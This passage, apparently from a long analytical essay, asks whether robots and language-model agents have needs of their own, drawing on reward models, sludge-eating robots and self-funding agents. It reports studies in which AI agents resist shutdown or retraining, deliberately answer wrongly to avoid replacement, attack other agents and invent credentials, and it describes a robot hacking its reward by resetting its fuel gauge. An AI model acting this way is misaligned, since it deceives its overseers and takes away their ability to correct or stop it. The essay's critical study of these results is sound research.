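This explains why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories. It also fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. However, the total amount of water they had received by either route determined when they stopped working for it.

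A robot that estimates in this way is in danger if its estimates are wrong. Suppose it judges fungus by its color and finds a field of look-alikes with no food value. The first look-alike, eaten at a reserve of 40, gives it a reward of 2,000. One step later the reserve is 39, and the next one gives it 2,040. Until the robot corrects its estimate, worthless food becomes more rewarding as the robot gets closer to starving. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their proof holds only if the estimates are right on average.

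The problem is worse if the robot can change its own gauge. Moving the reading from 40 to 100 lowers the calculated drive from 3,600 to 0, so the robot earns a reward of 3,600, while a real meal earns 2,000. A good learner will discover this and keep resetting its gauge instead of eating, until its power runs out. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes making estimates of a machine's internal state its main source of reward, which would carry this risk unless something kept the estimates accurate.

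Designers can also separate reward from need by adding a bonus. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed amount to the reward for very tasty food, and their simulated animals settle above the set point. Suppose the robot's tank can hold more than 100 units. Taking it from 100 to 120 raises its drive by 400, but if the museum has added a bonus of 500 for every fungus, the robot still gets a net reward of 100 and goes on eating. The bonus serves the museum's purposes, and the robot's behavior no longer shows which meals it needed.

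To test whether a robot's reward depends on its fuel or only on the gauge reading, we can make the two disagree for a while. For example, we could give the robot a lever that raises the reading without adding fuel and a fungus that adds fuel without raising the reading, then see which it learns to use. Animals also seek out saccharin, which gives them no energy, so a robot shouldn't fail for choosing the lever at first. But its falling fuel should eventually lead it to correct the mistake. For that, it needs a second sign of shortage, such as slowing wheels, and a way to revise its estimates when that sign disagrees with the gauge.

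### Needs that affect how a machine learns

In the designs so far, a shortage does not affect the learning program, so a robot with 5 units left learns as well as one with 95. Man and colleagues wanted to make a network's ability to learn depend on what it was learning about, so that its own mistakes could harm it.

Their network classifies pictures of handwritten digits, and its *learning rate* controls how much it changes after each picture. A network with a very low rate can't keep up when things change, and one with a very high rate becomes erratic. The digits 0 to 4 lower this network's rate, and the digits 5 to 9 raise it. Man and colleagues compare this to someone who has to tell coffee from beer while drinking enough of each to stay suitably alert.

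At regular intervals, such as every 100 pictures, the network either "ingests" the current digit or rejects it. To decide, the program runs two simulations of the network learning from recent pictures, one at its current learning rate and one at the rate the digit would produce. If the new rate gives more correct answers, the network ingests the digit and adopts that rate.

Man and colleagues changed the network's surroundings by repeatedly picking two digits and swapping their labels. After a swap of 0 and 9, for example, a picture of a 0 counted as a 9 and raised the learning rate instead of lowering it as before. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random, running each 20 times.

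Without any swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate, even with up to about 10 swaps per pass through the pictures. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 pictures, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, but the self-regulating one continued to improve. It also had the best average accuracy when periods of frequent swaps alternated with calmer ones, although it tended to keep its learning rate high after the frequent swaps ended. Man and colleagues found much the same with pictures of clothing. They acknowledge that both sets of pictures are simple, that they reused the same pictures many times, and that they didn't compare their network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates.

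A more serious problem with calling this network vulnerable is that misclassifying a digit can make it miss a useful change to its learning rate but can't cause a harmful one. A real 9 should raise the rate even if the network mistakes it for a 0. But in the pseudocode that Man and colleagues provide, the rate changes according to the network's answer, so if the network ingests that 9, its rate goes down as predicted. A control that tries random changes to the rate and keeps those that improve accuracy would also help. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from testing each change in advance, and the digits would contribute very little.

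The network passes the renaming check, because its learning rate affects how it works whatever the rate is called. But nothing uses the rate up. If the network rejected every digit, its rate would stay the same. This makes it more like a thermostat than a hungry animal, since it would never have to "eat" in unchanging surroundings.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, suggest ways to make more of a machine's abilities depend on meeting its needs. A simulated agent's sight could blur as its energy ran low, its joints could weaken with wear, its memory could decay, and it could lose computing time as it overheated. If its energy also drained even when it was idle, it would have to keep acting just to see, move and plan as well as before.

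They join these needs to a second drive, called *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens later. In the simplest case, where each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A robot at a junction with four paths has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corridor where it can go only forward or back it has 1 bit, and with a flat battery it has none. Empowerment distinguishes two of the robots, because the battery robot's empowerment falls to zero when its reserve does, while the collector robot can still go anywhere when its count is zero.

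Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open for a long time has reason to understand the world well and to look after others it depends on. They accept that an agent can also gain control by forcing others to serve it, and they present these ideas as a research program, not a result. Hunger ends when the tank is full, but no amount of control over the future would satisfy the drive to keep options open. A robot with both drives might therefore keep acquiring things long after it had everything it needed.

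### An agent that is supposed to infer its feelings

Solms and his collaborators have a more ambitious aim, which is to build a machine that feels its needs. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent with three needs and no direct access to its own simulated body. The agent gets limited signals from the body, infers from them how urgent each need is, and decides which to deal with first. It also tracks how confident it is that its plan will work. Solms and colleagues think that feeling physically consists in the rise and fall of this confidence about survival.

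Solms and colleagues hold that an agent must keep its needs separate rather than add them up. If an animal in a burning building tried only to lower its total need, it might avoid the flames and suffocate. This is a fair criticism of a simple sum. Keramati and Gutkin's exponents give the largest shortage much more weight, but their formula gives dying no special weight. Falling from 2 units to 1 raises the total by 197, and falling from 1 to 0, which means death, raises it by 199. Solms and colleagues admit that their agent must also reach a single figure to compare plans, though it calculates that figure from needs it keeps separate.

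To judge whether their agent feels anything, Solms and colleagues consider a test from animal research. Zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine, which don't nourish them, and many scientists infer that the fish like how the drugs feel. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, experts on animal and machine consciousness voted this the most convincing single test. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass by returning to a place with signals that used to come before relief, because it would wrongly infer that relief was coming again. They go on to interpret these predicted results, which they call "putative results".

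They expect critics to say that such behavior would show only that someone had hijacked a reward signal, and reply that we could describe human addiction the same way. They also concede that a machine without feelings could pass the test if a faulty sensor registered cocaine as food, though it "would soon run out of fuel". They therefore conclude that the mechanism matters more than the behavior, and that an agent with the mechanism they propose may plausibly feel something.

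But part of that mechanism is ordinary, since any robot that averages the readings of an unreliable gauge has an estimate of its reserve that can differ from the reserve itself. Solms and colleagues also require, among other things, several distinct needs and a way of ranking them under uncertainty. They say that an agent with these features has states that are subjective, good or bad for it, and different in quality, and that a feeling just is such a state. Someone can accept all this as a description of how the agent works and still doubt that being the agent feels like anything. Solms and colleagues believe that nothing could perform the function of feeling without experience, but they recognize that this is controversial.

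The available measurements come from a related agent from the same group. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) put this agent in a grid of 36 squares with one source of food and one of water. It has to manage hunger, thirst and oxygen, and it dies if any of the three crosses its limit. To drink, it must go underwater, where its oxygen falls by two levels per step. On land, its oxygen recovers by only one level per step.

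Grimbly and colleagues tried two ways of giving an agent's urgent needs more weight. One gave the agent clearer signals about whichever need it believed was worst and less clear signals about the others. The other made food more attractive when the agent believed it was hungry and water more attractive when it believed it was thirsty. With neither change, the agent survived for an average of 67 of the 120 steps in an episode. Clearer signals alone raised this to about 100, and both changes together raised it to about 113. Stronger preferences alone gave about 80, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no effect. On 72 further layouts of the grid, both changes improved survival on average.

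These are good results for regulation, but none of the measurements is about feeling. The simulation is also rather generous in how it models attention, because it makes the agent's thirst gauge more accurate when the agent gives priority to thirst. An animal that attends to its thirst may get no clearer a signal from its nerves than it had before.

### Dying and starting again

In Grimbly and colleagues' experiments, each run has 20 episodes, and an agent that dies in one is alive again at the start of the next. This is normal in reinforcement learning, where "death" usually means the program resets the agent and its surroundings. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal only if it can reach a state from which it can't continue and no outside reset brings it back.

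A careless reset can reward a robot for dying. Suppose a robot with the deficit reward runs out of fuel and the program restarts it with a full tank. If the program calculates the reward across the restart, the drive falls from 10,000 to 0 and the robot earns 10,000, five times what it earns for a meal at a reserve of 40. If the program instead ignores everything after death, a robot in a field without food loses some reward at every step, so it would lose less by driving off a cliff immediately. A designer can prevent both problems by adding a large penalty for dying, but then the robot avoids death because of a number the designer chose, not because of anything it loses by dying.

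To check for this, a designer can give the robot a quick way to die that restarts it with a full reserve, and see whether the robot learns to use it. The designer can then check what the robot keeps after the restart. If it keeps its body, its memory and everything it has learned, it has lost only some time by dying.

Animals have to learn to stay alive without first experiencing death. Keramati and Gutkin show how their reward might make this possible. They simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point and could move one unit closer or farther at each step. It moved at random at first, but it lost reward each time it moved away, so it gradually learned to turn back. In a million steps it never got more than 40 units from the set point, and among 100,000 such agents simulated over 1,500 steps, the farthest any got was 61 units. These agents could always move back toward the set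 point, but a robot with 10 units of energy left can't if the nearest fungus is 15 steps away, so it has to learn to look for food before it gets that low.

Resets during training are not a fault in themselves. Natural selection also worked through enormous numbers of deaths, and a living animal benefits from them without having died itself. A robot could likewise learn in a simulation, where it can die and restart many times, and then work on Taros with nobody there to restart it. We should ask whether the particular machine we are judging would be restarted if it died.

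### A robot that eats sludge

Designers don't have to simulate hunger in a robot that runs on food. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory has built several such robots using *microbial fuel cells*, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons that form a current. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* describes the series. EcoBot-I ran on sugar water that the team injected, and its own by-products eventually poisoned it. EcoBot-II ran for two weeks on eight flies, moving in short bursts and stopping between them to build up charge.

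EcoBot-III, which the team presented in 2010, has a gut that takes in liquid food, pumps it to 48 fuel cells, recirculates what they don't use, and empties the remaining waste into a litter tray every 24 hours. These robots need to get rid of waste because of the bacteria in their fuel cells. Nobody assigned them that need, and it would exist even if no engineer had named it, so it is a much better example of a real need than a variable called hunger.

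Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report in *EcoBot-III* that their robot ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure required human intervention. Edwards (2010) reports in *Self-sustaining robot has an artificial gut* that the robot used only 1 percent of the energy in its food.

People had arranged a great deal for EcoBot-III, although Edwards describes it as maintaining itself unaided. It lived in a closed arena that kept the temperature steady, and a steel track carried it between supplies of wastewater and tap water. Boing Boing (2010) reports that its food was processed sewage containing minerals, salts and yeast extracts. The team hoped that it would eventually eat flies. The robot had to digest its food but hardly had to find it. If someone had moved the food away from the track, the robot would presumably still have gone to the usual place.

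Ieropoulos calls the arrangement "artificial symbiosis". The bacteria power the machine, and the machine fetches the food that keeps them alive. This makes it harder to say what needs the sludge. The bacteria do, on every theory that gives an engineered bacterium a good of its own. The machine needs it at least in the way the battery robot needs fungus. But if the bacteria starved to death, more sludge wouldn't restart the machine until somebody supplied new bacteria. EcoBot-III is closer to the self-rebuilding robot in this one respect, because it contains a part that dies without food and that its own activity keeps alive.

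The rest of the robot is different. A broken pump stopped it on the seventh day, and more sludge could not have fixed it. In *Artificial symbiosis in EcoBots*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues define energetic autonomy as the ability to stay viable for long periods without falling into an "irrecoverable debt in any vital resource". Unlike Pfeifer and Scheier's definition, this one does not include the owner's litter. If a working pump counts as a vital resource, EcoBot-III fell into such a debt.

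A robot that starts with a charged battery or a full stomach may run for days without gaining any energy from what it eats, so a long run alone doesn't show that it can feed itself. Ieropoulos planned to calculate how long the next model could run on its starting energy, so that any running beyond that point had to be powered by flies it had caught.

### Robots made from other robots' parts

EcoBot-III would have needed to take in parts, as well as fuel, to repair its pump. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes robots that take in parts. Hod Lipson, a member of the team, said in a Columbia Engineering release that people can't maintain ever more robots, so robots "must ultimately learn to take care of themselves."

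The basic part is a bar called a Truss Link. It is 28 centimeters long, can extend to 43, and has a magnet at each end that lets it join other bars at almost any angle. A single bar can only crawl forward and back. In the main demonstration, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66 percent faster on a slope.

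In another experiment, a robot replaced a bar whose battery was supposed to have run down. It attached itself to a fresh bar, and the "dead" one pulled in its magnets, dropped off and rolled away. The robot then toppled over twice to reach the right position and picked up the replacement.

Wyder and colleagues set two conditions for robot metabolism. The robot must grow without physical help, except from robots made of the same parts, and it may receive only energy and robot parts. The conditions don't specify who controls the robot. In all the physical experiments, a person at a keyboard either steered the bars directly or started prepared sequences of movements. The table compares what people supplied to each of these robots.

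| | EcoBot-III | Truss Links |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Sludge and water at fixed places | Charged batteries |
| New parts | None | Finished bars, each with over $200 of materials |
| Control | The robot's own, along a track | A person at a keyboard |
| Surroundings | A closed arena at a steady temperature | A carpeted slope with a ledge and a weighted cylinder to lean on |

Even with a person in control, the tetrahedron was hard to make. The team adjusted the surroundings over 37 attempts while the operator learned to steer, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. They also ran 2,000 simulations, each 20 minutes long, in which the bars moved at random without an operator. The flat shape appeared in 44 percent of them, partly because the bars started close together, but no tetrahedron formed. Wyder and colleagues infer that one would have appeared eventually.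 That may be so, but growing at random is very different from looking for a new part because one has been lost, and the bars don't yet have the sensors to do that.

Despite the talk of metabolism, a robot made of Truss Links is so far a battery-powered robot that can change its shape and swap its parts. It takes in parts more like a patient receiving a transplant than an animal digesting food. Unlike the self-rebuilding robot, which turns fungus into joints, it can't turn raw material into a new bar. Its bars also don't decay when idle, and the "dead" bar would presumably work again with a charged battery, so by the restart check it isn't dead.

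## Language-model agents that must pay to keep running

A program on a rented computer depends on money to keep running, as EcoBot-III depended on sludge. A *language model* is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. If someone connects it to tools that let it send emails, write files or make payments, it becomes an *agent*. Every step uses computing time that somebody has to pay for, so a designer can require an agent to earn that money and stop it when it can't pay. Unlike the robots described so far, these agents can write fluently about dying, which makes it harder to judge whether they need anything.

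### Eight models on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested whether language models would act to survive without being told to. They simulated agents on a 30-by-30 grid and had a language model choose each agent's actions. Agents used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put, and 150 to reproduce. An agent that reached an energy source gained 50 units, and the program removed any agent that ran out. Agents could also give energy to their neighbors, or kill them and take theirs. The basic instructions explained these rules but set no goal.

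The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and newer ones have since replaced them. When food was plentiful, agents gathered it without being told to, and those running on GPT-4o-mini, the only model in the reproduction experiment, multiplied exponentially. In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food. Each could survive about 20 steps by standing still. An agent that killed the other would live longer but still die.

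Masumori and Ikegami also tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete a task. They told the agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version and crossed a poison zone in the other, where the instructions included a warning that "you will die soon" after stepping on the poison. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the instruction through poison | Followed it on the safe path |
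|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 33 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 83 | 100 |

Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks the first evidence of genuine survival instincts in language models. But five of the eight models never attacked in this test, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 percent of trials. The instructions gave agents no goal, but they were not entirely neutral. They said agents could "attack and kill" and would "die" without energy, and at every step the program listed the agent's age as "steps survived" and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami found similar behavior in preliminary trials that left out the word "kill"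 but apparently kept the rule about dying.

Adding one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game cut its attacks from 83 percent of trials to 17 percent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this shows the attacks reflected a real instinct and not strategic play. The result is at least as much evidence against an instinct, because energy and removal worked exactly as before, and a need for energy should not have changed with the wording. The evidence is also weak. The published averages fit six trials per condition, which would mean that GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the added sentence and one trial with it. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

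The poison test has a different problem, because the poison may well have killed agents before they reached the treasure. The three models that always followed the instruction got about half as far north through the poison as on the safe path. If it did kill them, an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to go in.

These experiments at least leave survival out of the agents' instructions. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), the prompt made survival each agent's "primary goal", so the agents may have tried to survive simply because they were told to.

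### Agents with bills to pay

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in February 2026, is open-source software for agents that have to fund themselves. On its first run, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and prompts its creator for a name and a starting instruction. It then tracks its balance, switches to a cheaper language model and drops less important work when money runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. A shortage of money therefore affects how well the agent can think, but only because of a rule in the software.

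Conway Research says of its Automaton agents, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing", and calls this rule "physics", though it consists of a price list and a line of code. An agent's creator can also top up its balance with a single command, so an agent that is still running hasn't necessarily earned anything. Conway Research advertises Automaton as the first AI that can earn its own existence "without needing a human", but gives no earnings to support this. In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Christopher (2026) points out that agents already had wallets, ways to pay and regular wake-ups, and that the new idea was to combine them around the rule that an agent must earn enough or stop. In the week of the launch, Christopher wrote that it was "yet to be verified" whether Conway's marketplace for computing worked at any meaningful scale.

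Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe what it would take for the advertisement to be true. They distinguish four levels of independence. At the lowest, a sponsor pays for everything. At the next, the agent covers its own costs, which requires

expected income ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

over some period, such as a week. An agent at the third level can also set up copies of itself on other computers, and one at the fourth can revise its own strategies and code. Qu and colleagues think such agents could arrive soon but accept that no complete example exists. They cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since, but completing a job doesn't guarantee a profit, and they complain that no comprehensive benchmark measures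 income and costs together. They also restrict their discussion to agents whose overall goals come from a developer. Even an agent at the highest level would then own its money but not its purpose.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the best-documented attempt, gave six agents $600 each and no assigned task, and counted running out of money as death. Five used models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the sixth ran on a local model. None earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. People also opened accounts for them, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. In mid-June, after about twelve weeks, a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first money any agent earned on its own.

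Masumori and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions. The software they started with told agents not to pursue self-preservation. In late April they removed that instruction and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. The agents then began to act unprompted much more often, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether this behavior was spontaneous or an effect of the new description.

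Sami's blog gives different figures. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* reports $50 from a single contract and a budget of $30 a day. The total spent is 79 times $30, but three weeks earlier *What $15 a Day Buys You* had put the budget at $15. These figures are a language model's own account of its finances, which is less reliable than a bank statement.

Retellings depart further from the researchers' record. In Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, which drew on a single thread on X, five of the agents go broke and sami supports itself unsupervised. The researchers' record stops in mid-June, so other agents may have shut down later, but in June sami was running on an allowance.

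Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a smaller trial in which one language model simulated the internet while another tried to earn money on it. The experimenter told each agent to make money "by any means necessary" and warned that it would "DIE" if it ran out of tokens, the small pieces of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model. Every $100 it earned would buy a million more tokens. An agent with 10,000 tokens kept checking its budget, grouped its actions to save tokens, and wrote near the end that it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens" than cheat. An agent with a million tokens explored more widely and invented a name, address and work experience for job applications.

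Neither agent earned anything. With only one run for each budget, the difference between them may be due to chance. Both agents concluded early on that they were in a simulation. In another run, the experimenter told an agent that it was not in one, but this only seemed to encourage the idea. So we can learn little from the trial about how they would treat a real threat.

| | Who supplies the money | Who sets the goal and rules | Reported income |
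|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | The creator, until the agent earns | The creator and Conway Research | None |
| OpenLife | The researchers | The researchers | $5 by mid-June 2026 |
| Simulated trial | The experimenter, as a token budget | The experimenter | Nothing |

In every case, somebody else also trained the language model. By September 2026, agents were emailing strangers to look for paid work that would fund their token budgets. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes hiring one out of curiosity. Like sami's book, the piece it sold was about being an AI agent. Such sales bring in real income, but they may depend on novelty.

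### Three explanations

An agent that starts looking urgently for work when it is down to its last few dollars may be continuing a pattern in human text. When people in stories, news reports and memoirs run out of food or money, they usually try to get more, and a model that has learned to continue such text will tend to do the same. Masumori and Ikegami think the behavior on their grid came from this pattern.

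Another explanation is that staying on helps the agent complete its task. An agent asked to finish a report by Friday can't do so if it shuts down on Thursday.

Another possibility is that the agent looks for work because it has a *need of its own*, so that stopping would be bad for it whatever happened to the report. The explanations can overlap, as they do in people, who learn from stories and plan their work but would starve without food. An agent could also have a need that doesn't affect its behavior, like a battery robot with a broken camera.

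### Needs that come from a task

The task explanation has a long history in AI safety research. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces it to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued that a rational system with almost any goal would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win still has a reason to stay on until the game ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this *instrumental convergence*, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

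A small example shows why staying on is often useful. Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or stay on and then bring about one of three other outcomes. If we know nothing about its goal, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, it should stay on in three cases out of four. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a much more general proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that when shutdown is final, avoiding it is the best policy on average for most reward functions.

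However, not every goal leads to self-preservation. When food was scarce enough, Toda's mining robot did best by starving. Chin also stresses that a capable system may have a reason to stay switched on, but that not every AI system will necessarily act on it.

This kind of need lasts only as long as the goal behind it, like the would-be musician's need to practice. Suppose an agent needs another $90 to finish its task. If the client cancels the task tomorrow, the agent will no longer need the money, or even need to keep running.

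Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains such needs using Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artifacts. An oak grows and feeds itself by nature, whereas a bed has a purpose only because people gave it one. Once there is a purpose, though, some things become necessary for achieving it, as bricks and beams are for building a house. Aristotle called this *hypothetical necessity*. Fourie argues that self-preservation can become necessary for an AI system in the same way, once people give it a goal that takes time to reach. Making the system plan less far ahead should therefore reduce the need.

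Fourie adds that some of this behavior may be accidental. Aristotle's example of an accident is a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him. In the same way, a system's training and a user's request could together produce behavior that looks like self-preservation, although neither was aimed at it.

This explains well how an artifact can need things without having ends of its own, but it doesn't show that artifacts can't have them. Aristotle applied hypothetical necessity to plants and animals too. The claim that an AI system's ends come from outside depends on his definition of an artifact, and anyone who thinks the self-rebuilding robot has ends of its own will reject that definition.

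When a task is open-ended, a need that comes from the task can also look like the agent's own. An agent whose job is to make money indefinitely has to keep running indefinitely. Automaton comes close to this, since Christopher describes survival as its design goal. The agent's whole job is then to keep itself running, but that goal still belongs to whoever gave it the job, unless learning can somehow make it the agent's own.

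### Telling the explanations apart

Zhang and colleagues have the most useful evidence so far. They tested 15 current models as agents in 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person left the agent a decision about shutting down, replacing, restricting or retraining either itself or a related agent. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26 percent of nearly 7,000 episodes. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

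Some pairs of scenarios kept the decision the same but changed who would be harmed. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of episodes. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, the agent resisted in 54 percent. The agent itself would lose no more in the second case, so a need of its own can't explain the increase.

In another pair of conditions, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5 percent when it would not. The task doesn't explain this well, because it was to answer correctly. The agents may have had a need of their own, or they may have been repeating a pattern from science fiction, in which machines often resist deletion.

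The reasons agents gave for resisting also varied with the threat. When the threat was restriction instead of permanent deletion, agents resisted and cited their own fate in 3 percent of episodes, down from 10 percent. They resisted and cited the task in 12 percent of episodes under either threat. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reasons an agent gives may not be what drives it. But the two kinds of resistance responded to different changes, so they probably have different causes.

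Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, had ten models play investors who choose internet memes, some of them harmful. An incentive to survive economically raised harmful choices by 15 percentage points on average. To find out whether survival itself mattered, we would also need to test an equally large reward unrelated to survival. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and concludes that they can't yet show whether the models were reasoning about a goal or following simpler patterns triggered by the scenarios.

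The grid simulation would be a good place to try, because a programmer can change its rules and its wording separately. The table shows what each explanation predicts about an agent's efforts to keep its energy up, if the agent has time to learn what the rules do.

| Change | Pattern in text | Use for the task | Need of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call energy "variable 7" and remove all talk of death | Efforts fade | Efforts continue if the task requires them | Efforts continue |
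| Keep the word "die", but restore the agent at once with nothing lost | Efforts continue | Efforts stop | Efforts stop |
| Cancel the task and change nothing else | Efforts continue | Efforts stop | Efforts continue |
| Make permanent shutdown the only way to complete the task | Depends on the wording | The agent shuts down | The agent probably resists |

The last test avoids the flaw in the poison experiment, because shutting down would complete the task. It still isn't decisive, since an agent with needs of its own might shut down to complete the task, just as people sometimes give up their lives for a cause.

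A capable model might also work out what "variable 7" stands for and resume writing like a person in danger. Engineers could also train an agent to keep the variable high whatever its task and wording. That agent would match the last column in most rows, but if nothing happened to it when the variable reached zero, it would be no worse off than the collector robot with a count of zero. These comparisons can rule out a pattern or a task as the whole explanation, but to show that the agent needs the energy, we would still have to say what it loses without it.

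### What would the needer be?

If an agent built with Automaton runs out of money, whether anything dies depends on what we take the agent to be. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several things that a language model's "I" might refer to. One is the underlying model, including its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Others are the running process that produces the words, the part of that process serving one user, and the model together with the saved state of a single conversation. For an agent that must pay to keep running, we can add its wallet, memory and instructions.

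| What the agent is | When it ends | What an unpaid bill does |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | When no copy exists anywhere | Nothing |
| One running instance | When that process stops | Ends it sooner, at most |
| The wallet, memory and instructions together | When they no longer exist | Stops it, perhaps only for a while |

The weights don't need the agent's earnings, because the company that trained the model keeps copies and plenty of other customers pay to use it. A running instance needs computing time, but only until its session ends, so next month's income is no use to it. Sami's writings confuse the end of a session with a shutdown for lack of money. In *Day 6*, sami openlife claims to "die every 30 minutes", when a session ends. *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026) describes a shutdown, "possibly forever", when the money is gone, and only that would give sami a reason to save.

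The best candidate for something that needs the money is the agent made up of the wallet, memory and instructions, because money keeps them in use from one session to the next. This agent can survive a change of weights, as an Automaton does when it switches to a cheaper model. Conway Research goes further and calls the wallet the agent's identity. But an empty wallet still exists, so by that standard an agent that can't pay still exists too.

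If the agent's files survive, or anyone has a backup, the agent is in much the same position as the battery robot, since a payment next year could start it again. If the hosting company deletes the files of customers who don't pay and there is no backup, no later payment will bring the agent back, which makes it more like the self-rebuilding robot. But the files don't wear out, and the agent only pays someone else to keep them; it does nothing to renew them. The closest comparison is Bruckner's self-driving car, which maintains itself largely by driving to places where others do the work.

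Asking the agent what it is won't help, because training can change its answer. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained versions of five open models to describe themselves in different ways, for example as their weights, as one running process or as the goal they pursue. The training text explained what would count as the model's end but expressed no wishes or values. In hypothetical choices afterward, the models became more likely to reject options that would end whatever they had learned to describe as themselves. Rejections rose by 45 percentage points for deleting the weights, 52 for stopping the process and 8 for replacing the goal.

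Hao and Ho also asked the models to approve a shutdown in which an identical copy would take over. Models trained to identify with their weights agreed 74 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for those trained to identify with a single process. Training a model to describe itself differently can therefore change what it treats as its death. If we trained a model to object to the end of every session, its objections would give us no reason to think that a session needs to continue.
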